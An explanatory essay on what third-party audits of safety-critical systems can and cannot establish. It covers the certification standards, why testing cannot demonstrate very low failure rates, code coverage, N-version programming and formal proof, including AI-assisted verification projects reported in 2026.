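# The limits of software verification and hardware validation in third-party audits of safety-critical systems

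## What third-party auditors are asked to confirm

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm. Examples include flight controls, infusion pumps, car brakes and railway signals, nearly all of which now depend on software running on microchips. Passengers and patients cannot inspect the software or the chips, so much of their protection comes from third-party audits. In these audits, a body that neither built the system nor is buying it examines the system and produces a report or certificate.

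The auditor has to confirm that the system does what its maker claims, which involves two different technical jobs. Software verification means checking that software meets its specification, the written statement of what a system must and must not do. Engineers do this by review, testing, or formal verification, which is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a stated property. Hardware validation means checking that a physical chip behaves as designed.

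Engineers use "validation" in several senses. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, developers validate that their requirements are complete and correct, and then verify that the design meets them. Medical device makers usually mean a check that the finished product serves its users. Chip engineers mean tests on physical silicon, and the term "hardware validation" comes from their usage.

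The conclusion of every proof or audit depends on some things being right that nobody examined in reaching it. These things are called its trusted base. If an auditor reads a program's source code and finds no fault, the trusted base of that finding includes the compiler that turned the code into machine instructions and the chip that runs them.

### From what people need to what runs in the car

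*Ecosystem for Trustworthy IT* (Lüth, Hutter and colleagues, 2023), a survey for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, starts from the premise that a system is trustworthy only if all of it is correct, from the applications down to the hardware. The survey divides a system into layers, which from top to bottom are user applications, the operating system, the binary (the machine instructions that run), the processor's architecture, its internal organisation, its gates and circuits, and physics. Software meets hardware at the instruction set, which defines the commands a processor accepts and what each one does.

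An auditor has to consider all of those layers and some steps outside the stack. People have to write down what they want the software to do before anyone can program it, and the chip passes through factories, warehouses and garages after its designers have finished.

In a hypothetical case, a carmaker orders an electronic brake controller from a supplier. The supplier writes the software, uses a purchased compiler to translate the source code into a binary, and loads the binary onto a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) chosen from a catalogue. The chip company designed the microcontroller around a processor core licensed from another firm, then sent the layout, a geometric drawing of the chip's layers, to a contract factory known as a foundry. Seven links connect the driver's need to stop to the controller in the car, and no single company holds the evidence for all of them.

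| Link | Question for the auditor | Who holds the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs to specification | Does the specification capture what drivers and other road users need? | Carmaker (hazard analysis, requirements) |
| Specification to source code | Does the code do what the specification requires, and nothing it forbids? | Brake supplier (code, reviews, test results) |
| Source code to binary | Did this binary come from this source, with its meaning intact? | Brake supplier (build records); compiler vendor |
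| Binary to chip design | Does the processor design carry out each instruction as the manual describes? | Chip company; licensor of the processor core |
| Chip design to layout | Does the drawing for the factory implement the design? | Chip company; vendors of its design tools |
| Layout to manufactured chip | Does this piece of silicon match the drawing, with nothing missing and nothing extra? | Foundry; packaging and test firms |
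| Manufactured chip to installed, updated system | Does this car contain that chip, running the audited binary, today? | Distributors, carmaker, garages, whoever issues updates |

The top link differs from the others because there is no earlier document to compare the specification with. Lüth and colleagues use the usual definition of correctness, adherence to a formal specification, so a controller that faithfully implements a bad specification is correct. If the carmaker's engineers never considered that ice might cover a wheel-speed sensor, the supplier can satisfy every requirement and still deliver brakes that malfunction when it does.

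The supplier is itself an outsider on the hardware links, as aircraft makers are when they buy catalogue chips. According to the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), the buyer usually cannot get the chip's design data, and functions that used to sit in separate components, where engineers could probe the connections between them, now share one package. The FAA considers it impractical to verify every possible configuration of a complex device completely, so it asks aircraft makers to study the manufacturer's list of known errors and deal with the relevant ones. They must also define and verify how they use the chip and, for the more critical functions, show that unused features cannot interfere with the rest. These requirements are sensible, and an auditor can check that they were met, but the evidence covers only one customer's use of the chip, so the underlying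 design stays in the trusted base.

The bottom link keeps moving after the audit is over. A car can receive new brake software a week after the auditor signs.

### Who audits, and under which rules

Civil aviation has the most elaborate rules. Its software standard is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. Regulators accept it as one way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software meets the law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the guidance as objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that a developer should have at the end. The developer produces that evidence, submits part of it and makes the rest available on request.

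The amount of evidence required depends on the damage the software could do. A separate safety assessment gives each piece of software a level, from A, where an error could be catastrophic, down to E, where an error would have no effect on safety and the standard sets no objectives. At Level A, developers' tests must achieve "modified condition/decision coverage", according to Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, a guide from a vendor of testing tools. If the brake controller had to meet that rule, and its code contained the decision "apply the brakes if the pedal is down and the car is moving", the tests would have to show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself. Developers can also use formal methods, including proof, for some of the objectives, under a supplement called DO-333.

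DO-178C does not explicitly argue why meeting all these objectives should make software safe. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) of NASA reconstructed the implicit argument by arranging the objectives as a tree of conclusions and supporting premises. For Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the main argument has two premises, that the software's high-level requirements properly refine what the wider system needs from it and that the executable code satisfies those requirements. A second argument, about whether the first should be believed, rests on the adequacy of planning, record-keeping, quality assurance and similar activities.

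Holloway and Graydon mostly failed to find the reasoning that joins premises to conclusions. In many places, neither DO-178C nor its companion volume explains why a given set of objectives is enough. Holloway and Graydon also observed that the whole structure depends on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements, both of which lie outside it. An auditor who confirms full compliance with DO-178C has therefore largely taken both as given. At Level D, neither main premise concerns source code.

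DO-254 is the counterpart for hardware. It treats a custom chip as "simple" only if tests and analyses can together show that it behaves correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions. Every other custom chip is "complex", and its developer must supply evidence about the whole design process.

These standards serve a numerical goal. A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA puts at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. British regulators derived the figure in the Concorde era by dividing a tolerable accident rate among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions, so it applies to each condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one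 in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The number applies only to hazards that can be controlled statistically, which excludes design mistakes. The FAA concedes that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. So it accepts "development assurance" instead, meaning planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This substitutes evidence about how people worked for a measurement of how often the product fails. The FAA defends its overall approach by citing the service record, which it judges acceptable after decades of use. That argument is fair for aircraft that resemble earlier ones but weaker for anything new.

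Outside aviation, the railway and process-industry standards derive from IEC 61508, a general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. It defines four "safety integrity levels". For a function in continuous use, the highest level corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. IEC 62304 sets out a development process for medical device software, with three classes of rigour based on how badly a failure could hurt someone. In Europe, government-designated private companies assess most higher-risk medical devices, whereas in the United States the Food and Drug Administration reviews them itself.

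The brake controller would fall under ISO 26262, the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508, and almost certainly under its strictest level, D. Suppliers often hire private assessors to check their work against the standard. A new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as verification and confidence in software tools, went to a draft ballot on 14 October 2026. The standard covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics but not nominal performance, so a clean assessment would not establish that brakes working as designed stop the car soon enough. Some of its requirements concern the product, and others the organisation that made it.

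In Common Criteria evaluations, independent laboratories assess products such as smartcard chips and operating systems against a stated set of security requirements, usually at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Common Criteria (2022) defines EAL1 so that an evaluator can complete it without the developer's help, by testing the product and reading its manuals. At EAL4, the developer has to supply the implementation of all the security functions, and the evaluators analyse a subset. EAL4 is also the highest level likely to make economic sense for an existing product line. EAL7, "formally verified design and tested", is practical only for products with tightly focused security functions. The formal work at EAL7 covers the security policy, the functional specification and the high-level design, but does not include a proof about the source code.

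A certificate under any of these schemes identifies a product, usually down to the version, along with the requirements and the level of rigour, and records the examiners' judgement that the evidence was adequate. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, quotes the official wording, under which an evaluation establishes "a level of confidence" in the product's security functions. DO-178C similarly aims for software that performs its function "with a level of confidence in safety that complies with airworthiness requirements". Neither phrase means that the software is free of errors. The confidence also applies as of a particular date, since Common Criteria treats assurance at the end of an evaluation separately from its upkeep in service.

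### Error, fault and sabotage

A machine can behave differently from what its makers intended or what people needed because of an honest design error, a random physical fault or a deliberately inserted flaw. The cause matters to an auditor because each one gets past different checks.

If the brake programmer treats a wheel-speed reading as kilometres per hour when the sensor reports miles per hour, every controller produced will have the same design error. Comparing a chip with its layout won't reveal the error, because the chip matches its design. A backup controller running the same software will fail at the same moment as the first. The FAA therefore counts errors in requirements, design and implementation among the sources of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels that were supposed to be independent. Review, testing and proof can all catch such an error, unless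 the specification contains the same mistake.

A random physical fault affects one chip, as when a flawed wire breaks or a stray particle flips a bit of memory. Reading the source code will not reveal the fault, because the code is correct. But engineers can estimate how often such faults occur, and duplicate hardware helps a great deal because separate chips seldom have them at the same instant. Regulators developed the one-in-a-billion arithmetic for causes of this kind. The FAA's terminology also treats an error as a possible cause of a failure rather than a failure itself.

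Deliberate tampering is harder to detect with both software verification and hardware validation. For example, an engineer at a subcontractor could add a few gates to the microcontroller that release the brakes after one particular sequence of sensor readings. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the sequence, because the engineer would have chosen it to evade them. Auditors would have no failure rate to estimate, and a duplicate chip from the same production run would contain the same gates. Even a perfect proof about the software would not rule out the tampering, because the proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes.

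Safety rules mostly leave sabotage to other documents. The FAA excludes it from the "external events" that a safety assessment must consider, and lists separate industry documents on airworthiness security. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added references to cybersecurity, according to the foreword to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*. Common Criteria assumes an adversary and grades products by the strength of attack they resist, but the grades mainly cover attacks on the finished product. From EAL3 upwards, evaluators also examine the developer's own security measures against tampering during development. At EAL3, those measures need only give "some confidence" that nobody will interfere.

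## What testing can show about rare failures

The FAA does not apply its one-in-a-billion figure to design mistakes, and DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from data such as program structure or defect counts. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the methods available when the industry wrote DO-178C "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Two papers from 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why estimating the failure rate by running the finished software for a long time and counting failures cannot work for the most critical systems.

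### How long a test would have to run

Software failures look random, even though software does not wear out, because inputs from roads, weather and drivers arrive in an unpredictable order and only some of them trigger a fault. Butler and Finelli therefore assume that every input has the same small chance of causing a failure. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then very nearly e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per hour.

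Suppose an auditor wants to rule out a brake controller with a failure rate of λ or worse, and accepts a probability α of being fooled. The best possible test result is no failures at all. So the test must be long enough that a controller with rate λ would survive it with a probability of only α:

e^(−λt) = α, and therefore t = ln(1/α) / λ

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the required test time without failures is roughly three divided by the failure rate. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

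| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | With one machine | With 1,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing works well for the targets in the top rows. It can even work for self-driving cars, if the target is to match human drivers. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for such cars, cites 275 million miles as the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. A large fleet can drive that far. The bottom two rows are the highest level in IEC 61508 and the aviation target, and testing cannot show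 before certification that a system meets either one.

The one-in-a-billion target is strict for good reason. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that system is only one of many on board.

Running the test faster than real time can shorten it if the system seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach the aviation target if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so engineers have little room to speed up its test.

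Developers could also extrapolate from their progress in removing bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs, generously assuming that the trend would continue until the target was reached. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, because bugs that cause frequent errors show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

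Changing the statistics doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian methods, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They show that, for an assessor who starts out ignorant in a particular technical sense, software that has run for t hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds for the next thousand hours, but not for anything close to a billion.

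### When the test differs from real use

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the test resembles real use. Each kind of input has to occur as often in the test as it would in service, so 30,000 hours on a dry track provide very little evidence about brakes on ice. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

Some recent work makes limited use of evidence from old conditions when assessing a system in new ones. In a numerical example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an assessor who starts out 80% confident in a self-driving system and then sees it handle 200 scenarios in a new area without failure. This raises the assessor's confidence to about 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an older area, where adverse scenarios were more common, raises it to about 90%,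 but even more scenarios from the older area would add almost nothing.

The records can also be too crude to show how a system failed. A safety monitor in a self-driving car can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real hazard, but some logs record only that a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that assessors using such data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

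*Certified Control* points out that, strictly speaking, any change to the code invalidates the accumulated mileage. Even a one-line repair can do unlimited harm if it is wrong, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time again. They also cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

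The hardest case is software that behaves differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test, ran the pollution controls fully during the test, and cut them back on the road. Regulators could not have discovered this by repeating the same laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads, where some emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

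Outside measurement works well against this kind of cheating, and it works better when auditors choose the cars and routes themselves. But it worked here because the cars polluted too much on almost every journey. If they had done so on only one journey in a million, the researchers would very probably have measured nothing unusual.

### What code coverage measures

Aviation developers also judge their tests by structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Statement coverage means that every statement runs at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision comes out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, the Level A criterion, also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can independently affect its outcome.

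The last criterion is attractive because it requires few tests. A decision with n true-or-false conditions has 2^n combinations, but n + 1 tests are usually enough to satisfy the criterion. For 20 conditions, that is 21 tests instead of 1,048,576.

The untested combinations can hide errors. Suppose a brake controller has two sensors that detect a locked wheel, and the specification requires a "sensors agree" signal whenever both report a lock or neither does. The programmer forgets the second possibility and writes code that sends the signal only when both report a lock. Three tests satisfy the criterion: both sensors report a lock, only the left one does, and only the right one does. The code passes all three but fails when neither sensor reports a lock, which is the case nearly all the time. Any sensible tester would try that case too, but nobody can try every case when there are 20 conditions.

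Coverage also does not measure whether the tests include awkward numbers, unusual timing or a long sequence of events that leaves the program in a strange state. It cannot show that the programmer forgot to write the code for a requirement, because there is no code to cover. It is most useful for finding code that tests based on the requirements never reach, which developers then have to explain. An auditor can check this quite easily, but cannot turn a coverage percentage into a failure rate.

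### Several versions of one program

Engineers duplicate hardware to guard against random faults, and N-version programming is an attempt to guard against design errors in a similar way. Separate teams each write a version of the program from one specification, and the system either takes the majority output or falls back to a safe state if the versions disagree. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red whenever the results differed.

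Using several versions makes a system far more reliable if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions. Two of them would fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours, and engineers could establish this rate by testing each version only against its own, much higher failure rate. Without independence, the probability of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

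Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the outputs with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

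Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two versions failed, and on two of those cases, eight did. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

Some of the shared faults came from shared misunderstandings. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out the 180-degree case. Versions from both universities had faults in common. According to Littlewood and Strigini, failures also coincide because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

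The experiment also shows how errors survive ordinary testing. One programmer used the wrong index in a function call, and that version failed on 1,297 of the million cases. A fault that rare has about a 77% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests. The tests may well execute the faulty line without producing a wrong answer, and the line would still count as covered.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper is fairly careful about its claims. The programs were small, the result applies to one problem, and Knight and Leveson write that N-version programming may still improve reliability, but by less than the independence calculation predicts. Airbus has had a good record with diverse flight control software, but an auditor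 has no way to calculate the improvement in reliability for a particular system.

For the most critical systems, more experiments cannot establish how often separately written versions of a program will fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, but a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

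Cost used to be the other objection to N-version programming, but language models have largely removed it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that programs are cheap to produce. But these versions are not necessarily independent. Several programs from the same model could easily contain the same mistakes, and different models may have been trained on much of the same code.

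### One tested channel and one that is probably perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of errors. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it is at least plausible that its design contains no dangerous error.

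Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is some situation, however rare, in which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, this cannot happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that B fails every time A does. This gives

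P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of B as a whole. A difficult input makes A more likely to fail, but it does not change whether B contains an error. With two ordinary channels, the difficulty of the input affects both, so multiplying their failure probabilities is wrong.

A common cause, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, could still make both channels fail. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for this, so the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands (p_A), B has a 1% chance of being imperfect (p_B) and C is one in 100,000. The total is about 2 in 100,000, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Showing with 95% confidence that A meets its required level takes only about 3,000 failure-free demands.

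If the engineers improve both channels so that p_A and p_B are each one in 10,000, the product falls to one in 100 million, but the bound falls only to about one in 100,000 because C has not changed. Shared mistakes do happen. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their fuel tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but its low-fuel alarm took effect only if both fuel computers had failed, and the aircraft's logic still classified one as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the failure to a conceptual flaw in the requirements.

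The other weak point is the estimate of p_B. A single failure in testing can disprove a claim of perfection, but testing cannot establish one, so most of the evidence has to come from analysis of the design, including proof. Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors have no experience of estimating p_B. An assessor's beliefs about the two channels may also be linked, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues discuss in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. For example, a failure in A may make the assessor wonder whether the developers of B also misunderstood the problem. One way to allow for this is to multiply the two claimed bounds and add the assessor's doubts about each. If an assessor is 95% sure that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% sure of the same for p_B, then the assessor can be 85% sure that the product is below one in 100 million.

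### Cautious estimates from failure-free operation

A Bayesian assessor who starts with a strong prior belief can reach strong conclusions from modest testing, but that belief is hard to justify. A company's good record is weaker evidence than it looks. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who starts out ignorant and sees a development method succeed on ten projects out of ten should still give it a one in twelve chance of failing on the next.

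To avoid claiming too much, an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate lies within a certain range, and then calculates the worst result compatible with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much more testing this caution requires. If the assessor begins by treating every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor specifies only the probability that this belief assigns to each of three broad ranges, the same confidence requires 46,861 demands. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to 52,320, even if the developers believe they have fixed the fault.

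These calculations still assume that test results are independent of one another. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that this assumption can make estimates extremely optimistic, because software with correlated results can pass a very long run of tests despite having an unacceptable probability of failure. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that if the assessor's initial confidence in the software is too low, a long run of successes will eventually reduce that confidence, so testing is futile until the assessor has some other reason to trust the software.

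For aircraft, the most practical response is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that flight tests before certification might amount to about 1,000 flights, against hundreds of millions over the life of a successful type. The regulator initially needs only enough confidence for, say, the first six months of a small fleet. If those go well, the experience supports a larger fleet for the next six. This is close to what already happens, and it helps explain why the FAA relies on service history. However, some of the evidence then comes from the first passenger flights, and the argument has to start from substantial confidence, gained through development assurance, that the software contains no faults at all.

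## How much software can be proved correct

Passengers board a new type of aircraft before it has flown for long, so the regulator needs evidence beyond its flight record that the software has no dangerous faults. A mathematical proof can supply part of that evidence. A test shows what a program does with one input, while a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Until recently, proofs about software took so much expert labour that engineers wrote them for only a few small programs. In 2026, AI systems began to write such proofs within weeks for software already in wide use.

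### How one argument covers every input

A brake controller has to estimate how fast the car is moving. One simple method is to take the fastest wheel, because a locked wheel reads too low. This program finds the highest of n readings, where n is at least 1:

```
best = speed[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if speed[i] > best:
        best = speed[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Four 16-bit wheel sensors can produce 2^64 different sets of readings. A computer testing a billion sets a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

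The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the "while" line. Here the invariant is that "best" is one of the first i readings and none of those readings is higher. It holds at the start, because i is 1 and "best" is the first reading. Suppose it holds before a pass through the loop. The program compares the next reading with "best" and keeps the higher one, so "best" is now the highest of the first i + 1 readings. Then i goes up by 1, and the invariant holds again. Because i goes up on every pass, the loop has to stop, and it stops when i equals n. At that point "best" is the highest of all n readings.

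The argument doesn't depend on any particular speed, so it covers all 2^64 cases and also works for a lorry with 18 wheels. A failed proof is useful too. Suppose the programmer had started with "best" and i both set to 0. The program would pass every test in which the car stands still or moves forwards, but would return 0 when the car reverses and all the readings are negative. Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck at the first step, because the starting value of "best" did not come from a sensor.

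Somebody has to think of the invariant, though. That is easy for a six-line program, but an operating system needs thousands of invariants that fit together.

### Why no tool can check every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no tool can correctly determine, for every program and every property, whether the program has the property. Let P be a property that some programs have and others do not, and that depends only on what a program computes, meaning which inputs lead to an output and what each output is. Then no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has P.

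The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program M and input w, whether M finishes when run on w. Assume that a program that never finishes on any input lacks P (if it has P, use the opposite property instead), and let Q be some program that has P. We can then build a new program that runs M on w, discards the result, and runs Q on the user's input. If M finishes, the new program computes what Q computes, so it has P. If M runs forever, the new program never finishes on any input, so it lacks P. An algorithm that could decide P would therefore solve the halting problem.

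Rice's theorem concerns a single algorithm that must answer correctly for every program. It is still possible to prove something about one given program, as with the loop above, so the theorem is not a reason to give up on software verification, though people sometimes cite it as one. A tool can also answer "don't know" in hard cases. This is acceptable in safety work because engineers can rewrite a program that the tool cannot handle, and a regulator can refuse to approve it.

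Rice's theorem also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real controller has a fixed amount, so an algorithm could in principle check every one of its possible states.

### Too many states to list

The number of possible states makes software difficult to prove correct. A system with n independent bits of memory has 2^n states, so 10 bits give 1,024 states and 20 bits give about a million. With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This growth is called state explosion. A microcontroller with 64 kilobytes of memory has 524,288 bits. Most of its possible states can never occur in practice, but working out which ones can is the hard part.

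Software that runs several tasks at once is even harder to prove correct, because the proof must hold for every order in which the tasks' steps can interleave. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three in about 5.6 trillion.

One response is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If it finds a violation of the property being checked, it prints the steps that lead there, which engineers can use to fix the fault. Model checkers handle large numbers of states by using one formula to represent many states at once and by ignoring details that don't affect the property. By 1990, researchers were checking designs with more than 10^20 states, though 67 independent bits are enough to produce that many.

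Interactive proof doesn't require listing a program's states, because an invariant describes all of them together. An expert states the invariants and guides the argument in a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This takes up the expert's time. Automatic solvers can take over much of the work, but according to the project behind Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, users often still have to supply assertions, loop invariants and reasons why loops stop (Dafny, 2025). Most developers have never learned to write these.

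### What proofs used to cost

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009, its developers published a proof that the C code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and the proof at 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day for each line of code. At the same rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years.

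CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code requires, took less effort by this measure. Dafny puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. But few companies would voluntarily put in even that much effort. Autexier observes that engineers have used formal methods only where a standard requires them, as at the higher safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, or where failure would be extremely expensive.

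Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would change this. Language models make things up, which is a serious problem in most work, but a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Some early evidence came from CertiRocq, a verified compiler. Experts had spent several months proving that one of its transformations preserves the meaning of programs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then proved the same for a closely related transformation, using the experts' proof as a template. People gave guidance but wrote none of the proof code.

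### The proofs of 2026

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. For two people, that is at most about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. They were still heavily involved, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

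Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can only reply with "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds for any order in which eight processor cores carry out their steps, and even if the power fails at any moment and comes back. The theorem applies to the compiled binary, so it does not depend on the compiler. For the processor, they used the official model of RISC-V, an open instruction set, and added their own models of memory, disk and other devices. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it, and one in the official processor model.

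The theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever print anything or that one program won't leak data to another. It also assumes that each core's writes to memory reach the other cores in a fairly orderly way.

Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, took on many more programs in October. They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random inputs to a software library to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000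 such inputs, so random testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks. They total about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

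The theorems cover only single-threaded programs that have a fixed memory budget, have all their library code built in, and run on a RISC-V processor under a model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and use dynamic linking, where a program loads shared library code when it starts, so the theorems do not apply to their binaries. The theorems also do not cover parts of a library that the test never calls. Anthropic could not prove some of the targets it attempted, and is publishing the specifications for those.

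A library that misread every number in a file would satisfy this property as long as it never crashed, and so would brake software that ignored the pedal. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this kind, which rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Proof can catch them if someone specifies the correct result. OpenNET reports that Claude proved one stronger property, that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard.

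Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced in November, was used to prove stronger properties of a single piece of software, the library behind the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified parts of the library as unmodified code compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. The properties are authentication, the secrecy of the initial key exchange, forward secrecy (an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become secure again after a break-in). The system's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust.

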